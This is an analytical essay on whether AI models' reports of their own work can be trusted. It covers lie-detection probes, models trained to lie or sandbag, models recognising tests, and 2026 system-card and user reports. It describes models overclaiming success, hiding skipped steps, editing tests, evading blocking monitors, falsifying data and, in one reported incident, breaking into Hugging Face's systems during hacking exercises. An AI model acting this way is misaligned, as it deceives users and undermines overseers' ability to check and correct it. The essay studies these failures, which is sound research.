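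Probes have become more useful since 2023 but not much more dependable as a measure of honesty. One trained on Llama 3.3 70B, using prompts that told the model to be honest or dishonest, detected lies in role-play with an AUROC of 0.964. AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen lie above a randomly chosen honest statement, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) repeated this with Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, and the score was only 0.696, rising to 0.816 after they adjusted the method. The probes did poorly on a model that concealed a trained-in goal, and the researchers dropped them from the rest of the study. They still consider probes useful in audits of leading models, and suggest that honesty may be harder to probe than other concepts.

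By 2026, developers had begun to translate models' internal activity into sentences. For Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic used a second network to describe in ordinary language the model's activity at one point in a text. An AI investigator then looked for places where the description included something missing from the model's output. In some of them, the model seemed to consider a caveat important but left it out of its answer. This is close to what a test of the code reviewer should detect. But monitoring had already flagged these transcripts, most of which came from an early version of the model, and there was no independent record of what the model believed. Such a description is therefore a good reason to investigate further, but it doesn't establish whether the model was lying.

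### Models built to lie

Scoring a lie detector requires knowing which statements are lies. Wang and colleagues therefore used five settings in which a Claude model makes false statements, and in each they gathered evidence that the model had the correct information.

| Setting | What the model does | Evidence that it has the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Harm Pressure | answers multiple-choice questions wrongly when the user has a harmful purpose | answers them correctly when the purpose is neutral |
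| Password Lock | solves mathematics problems badly without a password | solves them with the password |
| Secret Side Constraint | denies having received an encrypted instruction | obeys such instructions |
| Hidden goal | denies that it tries to exploit the biases of reward models | exploits them, and sometimes reveals the goal when prompted in unusual ways |
| MASK | makes false statements in a role | answers truthfully outside it |

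In the second, third and fourth settings, the researchers trained the model to lie. In the first and last, they used Claude Sonnet 3.7 as Anthropic released it, although in the first they had to supply the opening bracket of each answer because the model often refused otherwise.

They then tried to make the models honest without using labels or examples from the settings, to imitate the position of a developer who can't check the answers. The best method was to train each model on honest replies to unrelated prompts that encouraged deception, such as instructions to play down a car's brake problems. This raised average honesty from 27% to 52%, and adding a prompt that asked for complete honesty raised it to 65%. Training on ordinary text or code had a clearly smaller effect, so the improvement did not come only from the models forgetting how to lie. The hidden goal remained the most difficult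 case. Training brought honesty there to 36%, compared with 10% for prompting alone.

Asking the model was hard to beat as a way to detect lies. When a model was shown its own statement as a quotation and asked whether the statement contained anything false, it reached an average AUROC of 0.82. The best method reached 0.88, and adding an honesty direction to the model's internal activity reached 0.54. Even models that Wang and colleagues had trained to lie usually identified the lie when it came up in another context. The researchers take this as some evidence that lies consistent across contexts may not arise easily, but they note that they made little effort to build a model that lies consistently.

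I doubt that this carries over to the grader-simulating policy. The models in the suite lie in one context, often when a password or an encrypted instruction triggers it, and the truth can still be elicited in others. A reviewer that predicts what the engineer would accept does so in every context. If somebody quotes its verdict on the lost payment and asks whether it is accurate, it makes the same prediction and answers yes.

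The probe did little better than chance on Wen and colleagues' misleading model, although probes of that kind detect deliberately planted misbehaviour well. This is direct evidence that how a model came to mislead affects whether a probe can detect it. Planted misbehaviour comes with a trigger, and the probe may mostly be detecting that trigger. A model that has learned to write convincing wrong programs may have no internal state marking them as wrong for a probe to detect.

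Even in the suite, it can be unclear whether a false statement is a lie. After the password-locked model solved a problem wrongly, the researchers had it write the user's next message, and it pointed out the error in 77% of cases. But when writing as the user, it also found fault with 40% of the correct solutions. Wang and colleagues treat the wrong solutions as lies on balance, but acknowledge that the model may hold different beliefs in different contexts, none of which is its real belief.

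### When the model recognises the test

All of these methods assume that a model behaves the same way in tests as in use. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems for deception, and OpenAI examined this assumption in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025). They trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to read and reason about a written rule against covert actions, meaning deliberately withholding or distorting information that matters to the task. Across 26 evaluations unlike the training, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini.

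But the models' written reasoning often included statements that the situation looked like a test of alignment. To find out whether this affected the models' behavior, the researchers changed the reasoning so that it either did or did not treat the situation as a test. The models acted covertly less often when the reasoning treated it as a test and more often when it didn't. The researchers could not rule out that recognizing the test caused part of the fall in covert actions, and they gave no figure for how much.

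A simple calculation shows what recognition would have had to do to explain everything. Let s be the share of situations that the model recognises as tests, and let a and u be its rates of covert action with and without recognition. The overall rate is

$$c = s\,a + (1 - s)\,u$$

Suppose training changed only s, the share of situations the model doesn't recognise as tests, and the model never acted covertly when it recognised a test. For c to fall from 13% to 0.4%, o3 would have had to start recognising about 97% of the tests it used to miss. That seems a lot, so I suspect the training did change how the model behaves when it thinks the stakes are real. The size of that change depends on how many more tests o3 learned to recognise. If it learned to recognise half of the tests it used to miss, its rate of covert action in the rest would have fallen to 0.8%, and if it learned to recognise 90%,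 only to 4%. We can't get the true share from the model's written reasoning, because a model may recognise a test without writing that it has.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its assessment that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Recognising a test need not improve the result. In translated internal states of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found cases where the model judged the environment to be fake and knowingly failed a test of whether it would refuse a request.

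A model that tells the truth when it thinks someone can check its answer, but says what will please people when it thinks no one can, is following the proxy. If it correctly infers during a test that the experimenters know the answer, they will see only its truthful behavior and can't distinguish it from an honest model.

### What a decisive experiment would need

| Condition | Where researchers have met it | Where they have not |
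|---|---|---|
| The model has the truth and uses it for something else | Secret Side Constraint, where the model obeys the instruction it denies | tests with a strong grader, unless they add a separate check |
| The model can predict the grader's mistakes | human graders, whose mistakes are all over the pretraining text | small language models as supervisors |
| Both policies earned the same reward in training, and their answers differ in the test | Christiano's grid, on paper | MASK, which tests finished models whatever their training |
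| The experimenter knows the truth without relying on the model's word | strong graders, and most of the models built to lie | probes without labels |
| Ordinary reward training produced the behaviour | Wen and colleagues' misleading models | the three Claude models trained to lie |
| Recognising the test doesn't explain the result | nowhere in full; Apollo Research and OpenAI showed that it has an effect | MASK and the dishonest Claude models |

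The third and fourth conditions are usually hard to meet together in experiments with human knowledge. If the experimenters can easily check an answer, the grader could usually have checked it too, and then both policies give the same answer. Encryption avoids this problem. Experimenters could give a model instructions in several ciphers and reward its answers about them with a grader that can read every cipher used in training. They would then test the model with an instruction that it demonstrably obeys, written in a cipher that this grader can't read. An honest model should still report the instruction, while one that predicts the grader's answer should deny it. However, a model that predicted the experimenters' answer would also report the instruction, because the experimenters would know about it.

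## What do the strongest current models do?

Users of a trained model can't run an experiment like the cipher one, because they don't choose the rewards and rarely know what they were. But they can compare the model's report with its actual work. By 2026, models often worked alone for hours on a large task and then described the result, and a busy user might read only the description.

### Work that looks finished

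*Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood Research, April 2026) gives a detailed account of such reports. Greenblatt based it mostly on his own work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, Anthropic models that newer ones have since replaced. On large tasks that no program could easily check, Opus 4.5 and 4.6 often skipped the harder parts, exaggerated how well they had done the rest and claimed to have finished.

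In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to rewrite a program so that users could interrupt it at various points. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions, but the program kept using the old ones and still could not be interrupted. The existing tests passed because the code they covered hadn't changed. In its summary, the model called this an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether it had made the change, it said it hadn't.

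The models usually admitted omissions like this when he asked. One ran a script to set up new computers, saw it fail, but reported the job done. Another merged several attempts at a problem without mentioning that one of them had blatantly cheated. Both had the relevant information and gave it as soon as he asked.

Greenblatt saw the most cheating on very hard tasks with no clear-cut automatic grading, especially when the cheat was close to a legitimate step. For example, it can be reasonable to simulate parts of a software attack at first, but the models sometimes presented mostly simulated results as a complete success. On some sets of tasks like this, Opus 4.6 cheated well over half the time.

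He had not seen Anthropic's models tell a direct and obviously intentional lie, although one of his own safeguards came close to producing one. That safeguard let a model stop only after it wrote a sentence saying it had thoroughly completed the task and gone through a checklist, and the model sometimes wrote this when it was false.

Greenblatt also had other copies of the model review the work. They caught many problems, but persuasive write-ups sometimes fooled them. Runs that cheated got less done but looked better, so the reviewers' ratings could be a surprisingly poor guide to real progress. A developer who used such ratings as rewards would reinforce the cheating.

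### Why hide a skipped step?

Greenblatt calls this behaviour apparent-success-seeking, and thinks its main cause is flawed rewards on tasks that are hard to grade. Such rewards could teach a model to skip work without saying so. In an invented example, a model gets one part of a task right 60% of the time when it tries. The grader notices every failed attempt but only one in five silently skipped parts, and gives a reward of 0 if it notices either and 1 otherwise. The model then averages 0.6 by trying, 0.8 by skipping the part silently, and 0 by skipping it and saying so.

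Greenblatt attributes most of the behaviour to a patchwork of motives and habits that did well in training, much like the local habits Alex Turner described, rather than to a single, consistent goal of appearing to succeed. For example, the models preferred narrow tests that were sure to pass and avoided testing the whole program, perhaps because failed tests had usually led to low rewards. Opus 4.5 often stopped just before it reached the limit on how much text it could process, perhaps because training had penalised runs that went over it. Greenblatt presents these explanations as guesses, and he is unsure how much of the problem would remain if the rewards were perfect.

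Some lapses have other causes. *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a director at the chip company AMD audited nearly 7,000 sessions with Anthropic's coding tool and concluded that it had become lazy. Anthropic attributed this to several programming issues, including an attempt to make the model more concise. Users saw the model do less than they had asked, but could not have known from its behaviour whether training or a recent product change was responsible.

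Greenblatt is one experienced user, and he says his use is unusual. He gives models very difficult tasks and leaves them to work for a long time, which probably makes these failures more frequent and easier to see. Other users have described similar cases. Nolan repeats computer scientist Stuart Russell's account of a user who gave the same coding tool 80 files to check. It reported that it had checked all 80, but it had opened only 11. In the replies to *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a developer wrote that several times a week Opus 4.6 broke a test and then claimed, almost always without checking, that the test had already been failing. People who reply to a post about bad behaviour are not a random sample of users, so these reports are weak evidence of how common it is.

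An employee of an AI company replied that the account had made him think current models were more misaligned than he had believed. But he argued that they lacked the more dangerous traits researchers had feared, such as working out how training rewards them and acting on that knowledge in unfamiliar settings, or strategically covering up mistakes. Greenblatt agreed with much of this. He had expected models that cheated so much to hide it more often and admit it less. However, he thought some OpenAI models had reasoned fairly hard about their graders.

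Another reader pointed to an exception in one of Anthropic's reports. A version of Claude Mythos Preview had never started part of a job. When the user asked why it was taking so long, the model invented technical details and said that checking would cause further delay. The company employee believed that only early versions of the model hid mistakes like this, and that they did so rarely.

Greenblatt gave about a 70% chance that within a year the behaviour would be greatly reduced, or at least no longer be a main obstacle to using the models, and about a 45% chance that it would virtually disappear. Both forecasts are about tasks as hard for the models of 2027 as his were for Opus, so success on his original tasks alone would not confirm them. He thought similar behaviour would very likely persist where experts disagree and checking an answer is almost as hard as producing it.

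### What the developers report

Developers publish a system card, a report on tests of a model's abilities and safety, with most major releases. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra, released in September, with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On coding tasks chosen to tempt models into misreporting, Sol made misleading claims about its work four times as often as Astra. When a task required a search tool that wasn't available, Sol failed to mention the problem ten times as often. Astra also did better in tests of whether it kept to its limits:

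| Behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tries to get round a second model that has blocked a command | 5% | 0% |
| Tries to get round a warning or an access barrier | 64% | 19% |
| Attacks a forbidden system that holds the answer to a very hard exercise | 55.4% | 0% |
| Falsifies data in a simulated research task (tested by Apollo Research) | 36% | 0.17% |

OpenAI did not train Astra on exercises with planted answers like those in the third row, but it did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions on other tasks. Something Astra learned from those tasks evidently carried over. It may have learned to respect limits, or to avoid the kinds of action that graders penalise. Either would produce a zero in this test.

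OpenAI also replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff and had each model produce the last step. A monitoring program flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. It flagged minor misbehaviour, most often behaviour such as overclaiming success, in 13.6% of Astra's tasks and 19.5% of Sol's.

The monitor relied on the models' written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than earlier models to put incriminating information there. Some of the drop in flags could therefore come from misbehaviour that was harder to detect. The results in the table depend less on written reasoning, because an attempt to get past a barrier is visible in the model's actions. But Apollo Research found that Astra often recognised Apollo's tests as tests, and did not consider Astra's low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence about its alignment. Astra also sometimes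 repeated false claims when a person asked follow-up questions after it had falsified data, unlike the models that confessed to Greenblatt.

In September 2026, Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of the next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after it did not reliably stay within the scope it was given in internal safety tests.

Anthropic's assessments became slightly more cautious over the same months. In July, it reported "no new concerning alignment properties" in Claude Opus 5. It raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low" for its later models, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, because incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain how its models behave.

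A model can regularly hide skipped steps and still pose a low risk of catastrophe, so these assessments don't contradict Greenblatt's account. He did think that the system cards for Opus 4.5 and 4.6 made the models' everyday conduct look better than it was. He attributes the difference between the cards and what he saw partly to his unusual tasks and partly to Anthropic having improved its models on the particular measures it reports. He also suspects that commercial incentives may have played a role.

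### Measuring apparent against real success

Experimenters need two scores to measure how much better a model's work looks than it is: one that the model can inflate and one that it can't. A small experiment in 2026 was a step towards this. A researcher gave four models a prompt for sorting spam from ordinary messages, along with the messages used to test it. The prompt classified messages correctly about 75% of the time, and the models had to improve it by adding about ten new, varied examples. Copying the test messages into the prompt would raise its test score without making it better at recognising spam.

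Qwen3-coder copied test messages in 15 of 20 runs and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 11. The two models disclosed the copying in only two of those 26 runs. When the researcher complained and asked for replacements, the models copied again in five runs. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5 never copied a message outright, although Sonnet's examples sometimes followed the test messages closely.

The experiment counted copying but did not measure how much it inflated the score. To measure this, the researcher proposed also testing the improved prompt on new messages. If a prompt rose from 75% to 95% on the messages the model had seen but only to 80% on new ones, 15 points of the 20-point gain would be only apparent. The experiment tested four models on one simple task, with 20 runs each, so the results mainly show that the method is workable.

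Cheating can also distort measurements of a model's abilities. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured in hours of a skilled person's work. It calls this the model's time horizon. In June 2026, its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR did not consider these figures robust, and its tasks give unreliable estimates above about 16 hours, so the ratio between the two figures doesn't measure how often Sol cheated. But someone who saw only which tasks the model passed would have greatly overestimated its abilities.

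Developers already correct for answer length, which can make a model look better. Aditya Singhal, a scientist at Amazon, told Nolan that human graders had favoured longer answers, which taught models to write at length. On a test of answers for clinicians, OpenAI subtracts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, because longer answers have more chances to meet the grading criteria. This lowers GPT-5.5's score from 57.2 to 51.8 and Astra's from 68.2 to 64.7. The correction works because anyone can count characters, but detecting a skipped step requires somebody to check the work.

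### What were the agents after at Hugging Face?

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be solving hacking exercises broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had told them to do this. What they searched for there gives some evidence of what they had learned to pursue.

Nolan reports that OpenAI initially said the agents had inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers and went to look for them. But in August, after examining the agents' behaviour and reasoning, METR said the attack seemed driven mainly by an effort to understand how the exercises' scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

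If METR is right, the behaviour looks more like general reward-seeking than anything in Greenblatt's account, because a habit of finding out how the scorer works would help with any graded task, while stolen answers help with only one set of exercises. In the earlier experiment, by contrast, models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks rarely looked for the program that calculated their reward in a maze task.

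But an agent that has failed an exercise many times may investigate the scorer just to find out whether the exercise can be solved. When OpenAI later gave Astra similar exercises, the model's reasoning about how it was being graded was mostly about whether the task was deliberately impossible. Hacking exercises also reward searching for hidden ways in, so agents might show much less interest in the scorer on other kinds of work.

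### Proxy, ability or ambiguity?

When a model leaves work undone and reports success, it may have learned to make work look successful. It may also have been unable to do better, or have understood the task differently from the user. To separate these explanations, a user can change one thing about the situation at a time:

| Change | If it learned the proxy | If it lacked the ability | If the task was ambiguous |
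|---|---|---|---|
| State exactly what is required and forbidden | it may find another shortcut | little changes | the problem mostly disappears |
| Say that an expert will check every part | its report becomes more candid | little changes | little changes |
| Insist that it do the skipped part | it can do it | it fails again | it does it |

Models stay within their limits much more often when their instructions are clearer. In simulated hacking exercises run by the UK AI Security Institute, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the rules didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more clearly ruled it out. In OpenAI's simulated workplaces, Sol made unauthorised transactions in 38.0% of the relevant tests, but in 7.4% when its instructions said which actions needed the user's approval. Ambiguous instructions probably account for much of this behaviour. However,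 a model that had learned to score well with its grader would also obey an explicit rule, because a grader can easily detect when a model breaks one.

Clearer instructions did much less to reduce unfinished work. Greenblatt told the models to be thorough and not to stop early, but they often failed to comply or gave excuses, including nonexistent deadlines. Mythos Preview still cheated on about 20% of impossible tasks after clear instructions not to. Ambiguous instructions are therefore a poor explanation for these cases.

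Limited ability probably explains some of the unfinished work. When Greenblatt told Opus 4.5 to remove the old versions of the functions and use the new ones throughout, it did only part of this and didn't say so. He had to ask it several times to check whether it had finished, and he thought the cause was a mix of misalignment and limited ability. But another developer said Claude would reject the proper solution to a problem as too large a change and apply a quick patch instead. When he made it undo the patch, it carried out the proper solution, usually in less time than the patch had taken.

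Lack of ability is a much weaker explanation for the misleading reports. A model may be unable to finish a difficult conversion, but it takes very little skill to say that a search tool was unavailable or that a script printed errors. The models' quick admissions also suggest that they had the information all along, though an admission can be mere agreement. In the spam experiment, the researcher also sent the complaint about copied messages to the two models that hadn't copied any, and neither objected. Asking a model to list the unfinished parts, then checking the list, is a better test of whether it knows what it left out than asking whether it finished.

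The proxy therefore explains the reports better than it explains the unfinished work. Greenblatt's observations are only slight evidence of how the models would respond to a stricter checker. The models made excuses to AI reviewers but conceded when a human user even hinted that something was missing. This would make sense if people were harder to fool, but also if training had taught the models to defer to users.

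Developers, unlike users, can see the rewards a model received in training. They could collect training runs in which the model skipped part of a task, and compare its scores when it reported the omission with its scores when it didn't. If it scored higher when it didn't report the omission, it learned what its graders rewarded. If it scored at least as well when it did, but still doesn't report omissions to users, flawed grading of those runs cannot explain the behavior.
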